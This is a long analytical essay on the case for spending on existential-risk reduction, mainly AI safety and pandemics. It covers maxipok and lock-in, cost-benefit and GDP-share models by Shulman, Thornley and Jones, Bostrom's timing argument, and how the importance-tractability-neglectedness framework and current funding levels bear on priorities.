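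Tarsney compares two uses of $1 million. Public health programmes would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. For reducing extinction risk, he deliberately chooses a very low figure. He supposes that all of humanity's labour for a thousand years would lower the risk by one percentage point, and gives the $1 million its proportional share, which makes *p* two in 100 trillion. If humanity stays on Earth and goes on producing six billion years of healthy life annually, the benefit is roughly *p* × 6 billion ÷ *r*. It exceeds 10,000 only if *r* is below about 0.000000012 a year, or roughly one cancelling event in 80 million years. If humanity begins to settle the stars in a thousand years' time, at a tenth of the speed of light, *r* only has to be below 0.000135 a year, about 1.3% per century. (Thorstad points out that settlers might spend a thousand years building up each new colony before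 moving on, which would lower that limit to about 0.15% per century.)

With less severe assumptions, preventing extinction wins easily even on Earth. If $1 million reduces the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually holds 100 times as much value as it does today, preventing extinction still wins with *r* as high as 0.6% a year. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate for AI spending implies a reduction 100 times larger, though over one century.

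Tarsney then accounts for uncertainty instead of relying on single best guesses. Even with his very low *p*, reducing extinction risk is at least 47 times as good as public health if there is a one-in-1,000 chance of space settlement and, given settlement, a one-in-1,000 chance that cancelling events come at most once in a million years. He concludes that the case for longtermism still holds, but he is uneasy because, on some reasonable views, nearly all the value comes from very improbable futures.

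Some long-term projects also do better than others in his model. Preventing extinction can make a lasting difference, because extinction lasts and survival might too. A better constitution is easier to undo, and the next generation may adopt it anyway if this one doesn't. Tarsney therefore suspects that reducing existential risk does more expected good than reforming institutions or changing values. MacAskill and Assadi think AI could make institutions and values last just as long.

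### Two ways to change the long-term future

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi divide the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript *x* stands for taking the action, and *b* for the baseline, in which the same time or money goes to waste. Counting a catastrophe as worth zero, the action adds

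(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

An action has an **existential impact**, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and a **trajectory impact**, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe. Bostrom's maxipok rule is based only on existential impact.

They illustrate the difference with an example in which terrorists' weapons give humanity a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also fix authoritarian control in place and make civilisation 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. If a future without either problem is worth 100, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The net change is −4, from an expected 99 to a certain 95, but under Maxipok, creating the government would still be the right choice.

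Maxipok gives the wrong answer in this example because the remaining risk is small compared with what the government gives up to remove it. If the government gave up the same amount to remove a 20% risk, it would add 15, and maxipok would give the right answer. Improvements can matter as much as harms. If humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, making the surviving futures 1% better is worth as much as lowering the risk by 0.8 percentage points.

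### Are all futures either worthless or nearly perfect?

Maxipok would still be reliable if what MacAskill and Assadi call **Dichotomy** were true. This is the claim that possible futures fall into two tight clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, and that no action can put the future outside them. The only way to do much good would then be to make the high-value cluster more likely. MacAskill and Assadi consider three defences of Dichotomy.

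Bostrom has suggested that many civilisations that are good enough will eventually approach the best possible course. One reason to expect this is that people's selfish wants are easier to satisfy than their moral ones. Someone with a thousand galaxies has little personal use for another, so they could spend most of their wealth on doing good even if they care about it only weakly. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to own more than everyone else. People can also be wrong about what is good, and might fill the galaxies with temples to a god who doesn't exist. An immortal dictator might understand morality perfectly and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them.

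A nearly perfect future might instead be easy to reach because there is a limit to how good things can get. A hundred billion free and happy people on an unspoiled Earth sounds close to ideal, and few would risk that world for a small chance of something grander. But the limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it and high enough that the present world isn't already there. A limit on goodness also doesn't imply a limit on badness. Ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad. If so, some futures could be far worse than extinction, and making those futures less terrible would also do a great deal of good.

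The third defence is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, making every ordinary future nearly worthless by comparison. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. But most people would probably choose ten years as good as the best moments of their lives over three days of the best experience possible followed by ten years of nothing much. If they are right, the best possible experience isn't a thousand times better than the best of ordinary life. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided, partly because humans didn't evolve to be as happy as possible.

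Their strongest reply applies even if the best uses of resources are that much better. Different groups may control different parts of space. If one group makes the best possible use of its stars and the others waste theirs, the value of the future depends on that group's share, which could be 5%, 50% or anything in between. Changing the share would change the value of the future without preventing any catastrophe. They add that someone who is unsure whether Dichotomy is true should usually expect a spread of outcomes rather than two clusters. They recognise that this second point is weaker, because the theories on which Dichotomy is true might also be the ones on which the most is at stake.

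### Lock-in

Political and moral changes matter little for the long-term future if they wear off in a few centuries, as most have so far. MacAskill and Assadi think this century could be different because of **lock-in**, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

AGI could make a political order permanent. Rulers die and their successors may change course, but an AI system in charge of enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its current goals against the originals. Space settlement could have the same effect if distance makes star systems easy to defend, because whoever arrives first may keep them permanently. Short-lived power could also become permanent, since a dictator who is secure for ten years might use that time to gain another twenty,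 and have AGI by the end of it.

The research group Forethought published the paper and a summary, *Against Maxipok* (2026), which proposes that people who care about the long term work on "grand challenges". These are events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They include the first rules for digital minds, the division of resources in space, and whether powerful countries stay democratic while AI develops. Much of this is AI policy, so an AI budget might stay the same size while less of it went to preventing extinction.

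### What is left of maxipok

Defenders of maxipok can fairly say that Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Against Maxipok* has also argued against its strong form, but thinks the rule of thumb may have a good deal of value even if the strong form is false, and worries that MacAskill and Assadi make the two harder to tell apart. Their precise version is demanding, since it says that in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. Someone could reject that and still think that reducing existential risk is usually the best thing to do.

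The worst kinds of lock-in, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny, are themselves existential catastrophes, so following maxipok already means trying to prevent them. The rule misses smaller permanent losses and gains, such as the 5% in the world-government case. To act on those, people have to know which institutions will last and which are better, and they could easily be wrong about both. They can be more confident that extinction would be a disaster, at least if they expect the future to be good. Forethought agrees in its summary that reducing existential risk is as valuable in absolute terms as it ever was.

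Defenders of maxipok will find it harder to answer Thorstad and MacAskill together than separately. The most promising answer to Thorstad is that AI or new institutions will keep later risks very low for thousands of centuries. But arrangements that last so long would also determine who holds power and what civilisation values. Defenders who rely on these arrangements to argue that survival is so valuable must therefore care how good the arrangements are, unless they can also show that nearly all lasting arrangements lead to much the same future.

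## The argument from people alive today

People who care only about those already alive still have a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe, since it could kill people alive today. They can set aside the disputes over how long humanity will last and how good its future will be. Economists estimate how much to spend on prevention by asking what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying.

### What a lower risk of death is worth

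Willingness to pay is the most that a person or society would give up to obtain a benefit. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay at most $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and they could expect one fewer death among them. Their value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million. This figure applies to small changes in risk across many people, and isn't the amount a person would accept in return for certain death.

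As Shulman and Thornley explain, economists can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or infer it from their behavior. People buy smoke alarms and bike helmets, and workers demand higher wages for dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of preventing one death was $11.8 million in 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

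An agency multiplies this figure by the number of deaths a policy is expected to prevent, then compares the result with the cost. At $7 million a life, a $50 million road barrier passes if it prevents ten deaths but not if it prevents five. Agencies also discount benefits that come later. Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required agencies to run such tests on major regulations, and courts have struck down rules when agencies paid too little attention to the results.

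### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley apply the same test to global catastrophes. They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a total risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. The catastrophes they consider would kill at least five billion people out of a world population of fewer than nine billion, so an average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

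They propose a ten-year package of measures for the United States. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then has four steps:

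1. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The package passes a cost-benefit test even though Shulman and Thornley chose the lowest official value of life and the highest official discount rate. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. If the calculation instead uses the Department of Transportation's main value of life, a 3% discount rate, and the 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk that Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

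Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs add up to $319.6 billion, of which nearly $300 billion is for biological threats and at most about $10 billion is for AI. The biological spending also has the best evidence behind it. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the biological measures cost. The case for these measures doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. They call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three, but by the same arithmetic, spending $10 billion on AI would be worthwhile even if it lowered the decade's risk by only about 1 in 65,000.

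The argument's weak point is its estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This thought experiment makes the estimate easier to picture but isn't evidence for it. The package would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points, so their most cautious calculation leaves little room for error.

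Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't make the package the best use of every funder's next dollar. It costs about $2.2 million per American life saved. If it saves five million people worldwide in expectation, it costs $80,000 per life, twenty times as much as bednets. On these figures, a foundation that cared equally about everyone alive would fund bednets instead. An American agency mostly chooses among ways of protecting Americans, and Shulman and Thornley think the package is more cost-effective than much of its current spending on safer roads and a cleaner environment.

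### What voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument partly because they think the argument from future generations "overshoots", justifying far more than voters would tolerate. A government that followed it might raise taxes, cut pensions, and pay researchers large salaries not to work on any technology that adds even slightly to the risk. It might also build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else so that they could rebuild civilisation after a disaster.

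Shulman and Thornley would rather have governments fund every catastrophe-preventing project that passes a cost-benefit test, and no others. Citizens are more likely to support such a policy because it reflects what they are willing to pay. Shulman and Thornley also expect it to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy centred on the far future, since the best projects would pass the test and the rest would add little. This is plausible, but they have no measurements to support it. They illustrate it with a graph, but say that the position of each project on it is provisional.

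Their scheme can still take account of concern for future people by including what living people would pay to protect them. The US Department of Justice has already counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges for rebuilding after a catastrophe. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more. In one survey, the share of people who saw extinction as uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

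Shulman and Thornley ask longtermists to commit to this limit even where they could get a government to do more. Otherwise, other citizens might fear that longtermists would use the state to impose sacrifices on them, and might shut them out of policy altogether. The bargain is sensible, but it only protects voters from extreme demands if cost-benefit analysis doesn't produce them itself.

### How much of national income

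Shulman and Thornley ask whether one list of projects is worth its price. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much a country should spend on AI risk in total, and gets a far larger number. He starts by assuming that a life is worth $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year.

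But that is what people would pay to make the risk disappear, and nobody can sell them that. Jones's full model therefore includes how well the money works. People live through a period of ten years with a single chance of extinction at the end, and can give up part of their income to lower it. They place no value on future generations. If *s* is the share of income they spend on safety, the best share satisfies

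*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

Here *η* is effectiveness, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%; *δ* is the remaining risk; and *V* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. The equation is a first-order condition, which holds when another dollar does as much good spent on consumption as on safety. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for risk and 180 for the value of life, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety.

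In Jones's baseline, spending is more effective. The risk starts at 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half, taking the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones put it in a later talk. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. At that point *η* is 0.275, over 27 times the low value above, which accounts for most of the difference between 1.8% and 15.8%.

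The next table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time. The baseline value is in brackets.

| Assumption | Lower value | Best yearly spending | Higher value | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 2% | 23.2% of GDP |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (50%) | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP (50%) | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
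| Value of a statistical life ($10 million) | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
| Years until the danger arrives (10) | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

If people also care about one future generation the size of the present one, the best share rises to 29.5%.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that Jones assumes misaligned superintelligence would harm humans. If it has only a 50% chance of doing so, the risk halves and the best share falls to 8.3%.

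Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or money could do little about it. Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Jones compares such sums with the economic loss during Covid-19 to make them seem less strange. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. Jones accepts that the comparison has limits, since the pandemic was fairly short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Staying at home also directly reduced people's exposure to the virus, whereas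 nobody knows how much the same spending on AI research would reduce the risk.

### If the money works worse, or much better

In Jones's model, the best budget depends heavily on how effective the spending is. In the baseline, the first dollar buys roughly $3 worth of safety. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the first dollar would buy only 60 cents' worth, and the best budget would be zero.

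The best budget also shrinks if spending is very effective. If 1% of a year's GDP could do what a whole year's GDP does in the baseline, Jones's equations would give a best share of about 0.9% of GDP a year, because that would remove nearly all of the removable risk and more spending would achieve little. The best budget reaches 10% of GDP or more only if spending is moderately effective and stays useful through trillions of dollars. Someone who thinks a few hundred good projects would solve most of the problem should want them funded at once, but should want a much smaller total budget than Jones does.

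The simulation doesn't settle this, because Jones also chose its ranges. Those ranges exclude money working a hundred times better than in the baseline, and in only about one run in ten would spending a year's GDP remove less than a tenth of the removable risk. The 8.1% is also an average of what people should spend in each run if they knew its true values. A government that doesn't know them has to choose one budget for all the possibilities, and the best budget may not be that average.

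Later research has clarified the gap but not filled it. Jones's book-chapter version has the same headline figures, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concedes that the simple calculation from the value of life is incomplete because it ignores effectiveness. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies the same unknown in an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. A regulator wants to hold the monthly risk of catastrophe to about 1% and delay development by no more than a year. In Gan's main scenario, safety research has to halve the danger almost six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company does nothing else.

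No policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. At the assumed productivity, customers would lose as little as 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services under the type of plan Gan examines. Gan took the scenario's numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger.

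*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but extinction would kill the children too. The more likely people think extinction is, the less they have to gain from investing in the future, including in preventing extinction. In Jones's model, a 50% chance that something else would kill everyone first has the same effect as halving the value of life, and cuts the best share from 15.8% to 8.3%.

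### When longer lives justify the danger

Valuing present lives highly is also a reason to build advanced AI, if it could cure diseases. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone at the start. How much risk people should accept depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If each doubling of consumption is worth about the same, they should accept up to a 35% chance of extinction. Jones finds it more reasonable to assume that people who are already well off gain little from consuming more, which lowers the limit to between 2% and 5%. Even if AI made consumption infinite, the limit would rise only to between 3% and 7%.

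Longer lives make much more difference. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit would rise to between 26% and 29%. A person who would otherwise die of cancer has less to lose from a gamble that might cure it. Jones leaves out the option of making AI safer first, and treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Tom Houlden extended the model to allow for pauses, and a 2025 correction to that work found that pausing is best in some cases.

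Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, extends this argument. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligent AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years of life, that chance would have to be below 33%.

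Those limits apply only if the alternative is never to build it. When Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting is often better, though usually for less than ten years. He suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. In an online discussion of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objected that living people also want their children to survive and the world to continue. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, and that it isn't the view he would endorse all things considered.

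The argument also depends on when the benefits arrive. Jones argued in 2026 that they may come slowly, because production depends on its weakest links. Software is about 2% of GDP, so even infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer until other tasks caught up. The harm could come much sooner, for example if someone used AI to hack a virology laboratory. People who would die before the cures arrived would be taking the risk for very little benefit.

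### How large a claim on the budget

People's interest in staying alive can't justify putting AI risk above all other priorities. In Jones's baseline, people leave about a third of the removable risk in place because removing it would cost them more than it is worth. They might also accept some extra risk of extinction in return for longer lives.

The case for budget dominance depends on which budget is meant. None of the cases in the table takes a quarter of national income, and the one that counts a future generation takes less than a third. But the US federal government spends a little under a quarter of GDP in total, so 15.8% of GDP would be about two-thirds of its budget, or roughly $13,500 a year for every American. Voters would be unlikely to accept that, even though the argument appeals only to their own interests.

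Jones's more modest figure is easier to defend. In the 2026 talk, Jones said it was easy to justify spending $100 billion on safety, a third of 1% of GDP. That would be a very large sum for a single risk, about ten times what Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI over a decade, but it would leave more than 99% of national income for everything else.

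## Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A government that accepts Jones's case for spending $100 billion on AI safety still has to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. That depends partly on how much people already spend on AI safety. Philanthropists and career advisers often compare problems using a framework that takes existing spending into account.

Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky looked for causes that were important, tractable and uncrowded. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned these qualities into ratios, which 80,000 Hours adopted. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* defines them as follows:

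- **Importance** is the good done for each 1% of the problem that people solve.
- **Tractability** is the percentage of the problem that people solve for each 1% increase in resources.
- **Neglectedness** is the percentage increase in resources that comes from one extra dollar, or one extra worker.

When the three are multiplied together, the percentages cancel:

(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar.

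Separating importance, tractability and neglectedness is useful because the good done per dollar is hard to estimate directly. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores each factor on a scale where two more points mean ten times as much, so users can add scores instead of multiplying. Most people use the three factors more loosely. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* observes that very few of them try to solve the equation.

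### AI risk and pandemics compared

A rough calculation for AI and engineered pandemics shows how the factors work together. Ord estimates the risk at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics. If either catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people, removing the whole risk from AI would save 820 million lives in expectation, so solving 1% of the problem would save 8.2 million.

For tractability, suppose that 1% more resources would remove 0.01% of either risk. This is Jones's low value for the same ratio, which Jones calls effectiveness. For neglectedness, the table uses the spending of one funder, Coefficient Giving, which committed $351 million to AI safety and $65 million to biosecurity in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

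| | AI | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: lives saved per 1% of the problem solved | 8.2 million | 2.5 million |
| Tractability: % solved per 1% more resources | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Neglectedness: % more resources per extra $1 million | 0.28 | 1.5 |
| **Lives saved per extra $1 million** | **23,000** | **38,000** |

Pandemics rank above AI in cost-effectiveness, even though the risk is less than a third as large, because Coefficient Giving spent over five times as much on AI as on pandemics. Both rank far above bednets, which save 250 people per $1 million.

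This ranking is fragile, though. If the two problems are equally tractable, AI ranks higher whenever spending on pandemics is more than three-tenths of spending on AI safety, which it probably is once government money is counted. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the effort of people deliberately working on a problem, then lowers the tractability score if others have already tried many of the promising approaches for their own reasons. How broadly a problem is defined also affects its ranking, so comparing a narrow problem with a broad one can mislead. "Malaria", for example, looks more pressing than "global health" because it is one of the most promising parts of it.

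### From the next dollar to the whole budget

Multiplying the factors gives the value of the next dollar at the current level of spending, and that value falls as spending grows. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. At $1 billion, another $1 million is an increase of only 0.1%, and it saves 8,200 people in expectation instead of 23,000. That is still 33 times as many as bednets would save, so AI safety would still take priority over bednets for the next dollar. But the calculation doesn't show how many more billions AI safety should get.

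If tractability stays the same at every level of spending, each doubling of resources solves an equal share of the problem, so returns are logarithmic. The total good done by spending *x* is *w* ln *x* plus a constant, where the weight *w* is importance times tractability. The next dollar is then worth *w*/*x*, so spending ten times as much cuts its value to a tenth.

Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, explains why this pattern might be common. Suppose a research field has twenty problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, twenty that cost $10 million and twenty that cost $100 million. If the problems are equally valuable, solving each group does as much good as solving the one before but costs ten times as much. Cotton-Barratt expects the pattern to fail near the beginning and end of a field, and wherever one discovery matters much more than the rest. It must also fail once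 the problem is completely solved. If each doubling of funding solved a tenth of the original problem, ten doublings would solve all of it, so a field that started at $1 billion a year could use at most about $1 trillion a year.

Now suppose a funder divides a budget *B* between two causes with logarithmic returns and weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. At the best split, the next dollar does equal good in both, since otherwise the funder could do better by moving a dollar from one to the other:

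*w*₁/*x*₁ = *w*₂/*x*₂, and therefore *x*₁ = *B* × *w*₁/(*w*₁ + *w*₂).

Each cause gets a share of the budget in proportion to its weight. Weights of 9 to 1 give the first cause 90% of the money. With weights of a million to one and a budget of $100 million, the second cause gets about $100. So diminishing returns don't by themselves stop one cause from dominating when the stakes are astronomical.

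One risk might not dominate if returns diminish more steeply. In the earlier example of a small country choosing between vaccination and AI safety, the value of additional AI safety research halved with every $10 million spent. Raising the stakes a millionfold would then justify only about $200 million more, because twenty halvings cancel out a factor of about a million. That would dominate the small country's budget but barely affect a large country's. People who argue about whether AI should dominate "despite diminishing returns" often don't say how quickly they think returns diminish, although the answer depends heavily on that rate.

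A cause whose next dollar does much more good can still merit only a small share of the budget, because its weight is the value of that dollar multiplied by the money it already receives. Suppose AI safety receives $2 billion a year, global health receives about $300 billion (80,000 Hours' figure), and both have logarithmic returns. If the next dollar does ten times as much good in AI safety as in global health, the best split gives AI safety about 6% of the combined money. That share rises to 40% if the next dollar does 100 times as much good, and to 87% if it does 1,000 times as much.

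### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney make a similar calculation for the whole world economy. They assume that the world spends 0.001% of its GDP, about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk, that the only other use of money is consumption by people alive today, and that both have logarithmic returns. If the next dollar spent on risk reduction does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, the best share for risk reduction is about 0.25% of world GDP. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best share is about 71%, which would leave everyone with roughly $3,570 a year to live on.

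Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists put the ratio at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more, and they find both views reasonable. People who agree that the next dollar should go to existential risk can therefore disagree about where most of the world's income should go. Greaves and Tarsney separate such views by distinguishing minimal from expansive longtermism in three respects.

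| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of action | Perhaps only direct work on risks from technologies such as AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology | A very wide variety of actions can greatly improve the far future |
| Kinds of decision | Those of philanthropists, people choosing careers, and some policymakers | Nearly all decisions by nearly everyone |
| Amount of resources | Perhaps less than 2% of world GDP | Still true even if more than 50% of world GDP went to improving the far future |

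Someone could hold the expansive view in one respect and the minimal view in another. We call the minimal view on resources marginal priority and the expansive view budget dominance. The usual arguments support marginal priority but not budget dominance, because they rely only on estimates of what extra money would achieve at roughly today's level of spending.

The usual arguments are also about people who are free to choose any cause, and most decision-makers aren't. If a transport minister tried to give the bus budget to AI safety researchers, higher authorities or the courts would block it. A defender of the expansive view can reply that nearly every choice slightly affects something that matters in the long run, such as economic growth. Even a good breakfast makes someone a bit more productive, and if the future is large enough, that effect could outweigh how the breakfast tastes. Greaves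 and Tarsney find this suggestive but inconclusive, since nobody knows how weak such effects are.

A very large budget for the long term might be less grim than it sounds. In the bleak version, most people work in asteroid defence or AI safety laboratories and live on rice and beans. In the other version, useful direct projects soon run out, and the best remaining ways to reduce risk are good government, education and a prosperous population. Greaves and Tarsney find the bleak version somewhat less plausible, mainly because real people would burn out or rebel.

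### How neglected AI risk still is

AI safety has much more money than it had a year ago. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic sources of funding as of November 2026, though many of its figures are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
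| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
| **Total** | **about $570 million** | **about $1.85 billion** |

The total counts some money twice, because funders give to one another, and it leaves out spending by governments and AI companies. Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025 is higher here than in its own account because Manifund adds other grants on catastrophic risks. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else changed, an extra dollar in 2026 does less than a third as much good as one did in 2025.

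The field is still tiny by other standards. 80,000 Hours (2026) estimates that only a few thousand people work on the dangers of advanced AI, compared with millions on conventional social issues. The money expected for 2026 is less than 2% of Jones's figure of $100 billion for the United States alone. Greaves and Tarsney illustrate the minimal view with 2% of world GDP, which is about a thousand times the money expected for 2026.

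Funding for AI safety may grow much further. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year and a tenth of the spending went to AI safety, the field's budget would roughly triple again.

The field may struggle to use that much well. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) modelled a scenario in which $6.84 billion a year was available by 2028 but the field could responsibly use only $920 million of it. Funders already expect to give about twice that in 2026, so either the model was too pessimistic or some of the money is going to weaker projects. The model's starting figure for 2025, $220 million, was certainly too low. But some evidence from funders supports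 the worry about capacity. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. For now, an extra person who can find and check good projects may be worth far more than an extra million dollars.

### How funders changed their priorities

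80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it kept researching careers in many other fields until 2025, when it shifted much of its effort towards AGI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, also concentrates on AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the fund's 2025 money at 86% and biosecurity's at 7%.

Coefficient Giving has increased its AI spending very quickly while continuing to fund other causes. One reason for the increase is that more powerful AI systems have made it easier to run useful safety experiments, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In the framework's terms, the work became more tractable, which can offset its becoming less neglected. According to the letter, the organisation also generally aims for the next dollar to do about as much good in one fund as in another, but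 it applies this only sometimes across causes, partly because it divides its money between moral outlooks.

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended global health charities from $175 million to $1 billion, about as much as it expects to spend on AI safety. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) projects that its total grants will reach roughly $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025. To spend so much more, Coefficient Giving had to accept less effective projects. It had funded health programmes only if they saved a year of healthy life for about $50, and *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) doubles that limit to $100.

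Rapid progress in AI was a secondary reason for the surge in health spending. If AI goes well, the world could become so much richer that poor countries need less aid later, which makes it better to spend the aid money now. Expecting AI to transform the world within years can therefore lead someone to give more to malaria charities today.

### Overlapping factors and guesses

The three factors aren't independent. A commenter on *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* gave the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. If funding rises from $1 million to $10 million, a 1% increase pays for ten times as much of the work as before, so tractability rises tenfold while neglectedness falls tenfold, and their product stays the same. The overlap is therefore harmless to anyone who multiplies the factors using their exact definitions, but it misleads people who score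 them by feel. A problem may seem easy to make progress on only because it is neglected, and they then count the same advantage twice.

*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. The objection is sound where returns rise before they fall. For example, doubling a worldwide vaccination campaign's budget from $1 million would achieve almost nothing, while doubling it from $10 billion may achieve a lot. The philosophers William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a version of the framework that replaces neglectedness with "leverage", the effect of existing work on the value of further work. This version also covers constant and rising returns. 80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm, though it accepts that neglect is a good sign only if others have overlooked the problem for bad reasons.

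Tractability is the hardest of the three to estimate, and 80,000 Hours relies on judgement calls for problems that need new ideas. Its scale runs from problems where doubling the effort would solve 0.01% of the problem to those where it would solve all of it, a ten-thousandfold range. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies by a factor of only about 100 to 1,000, which would limit how wrong a guess can be.

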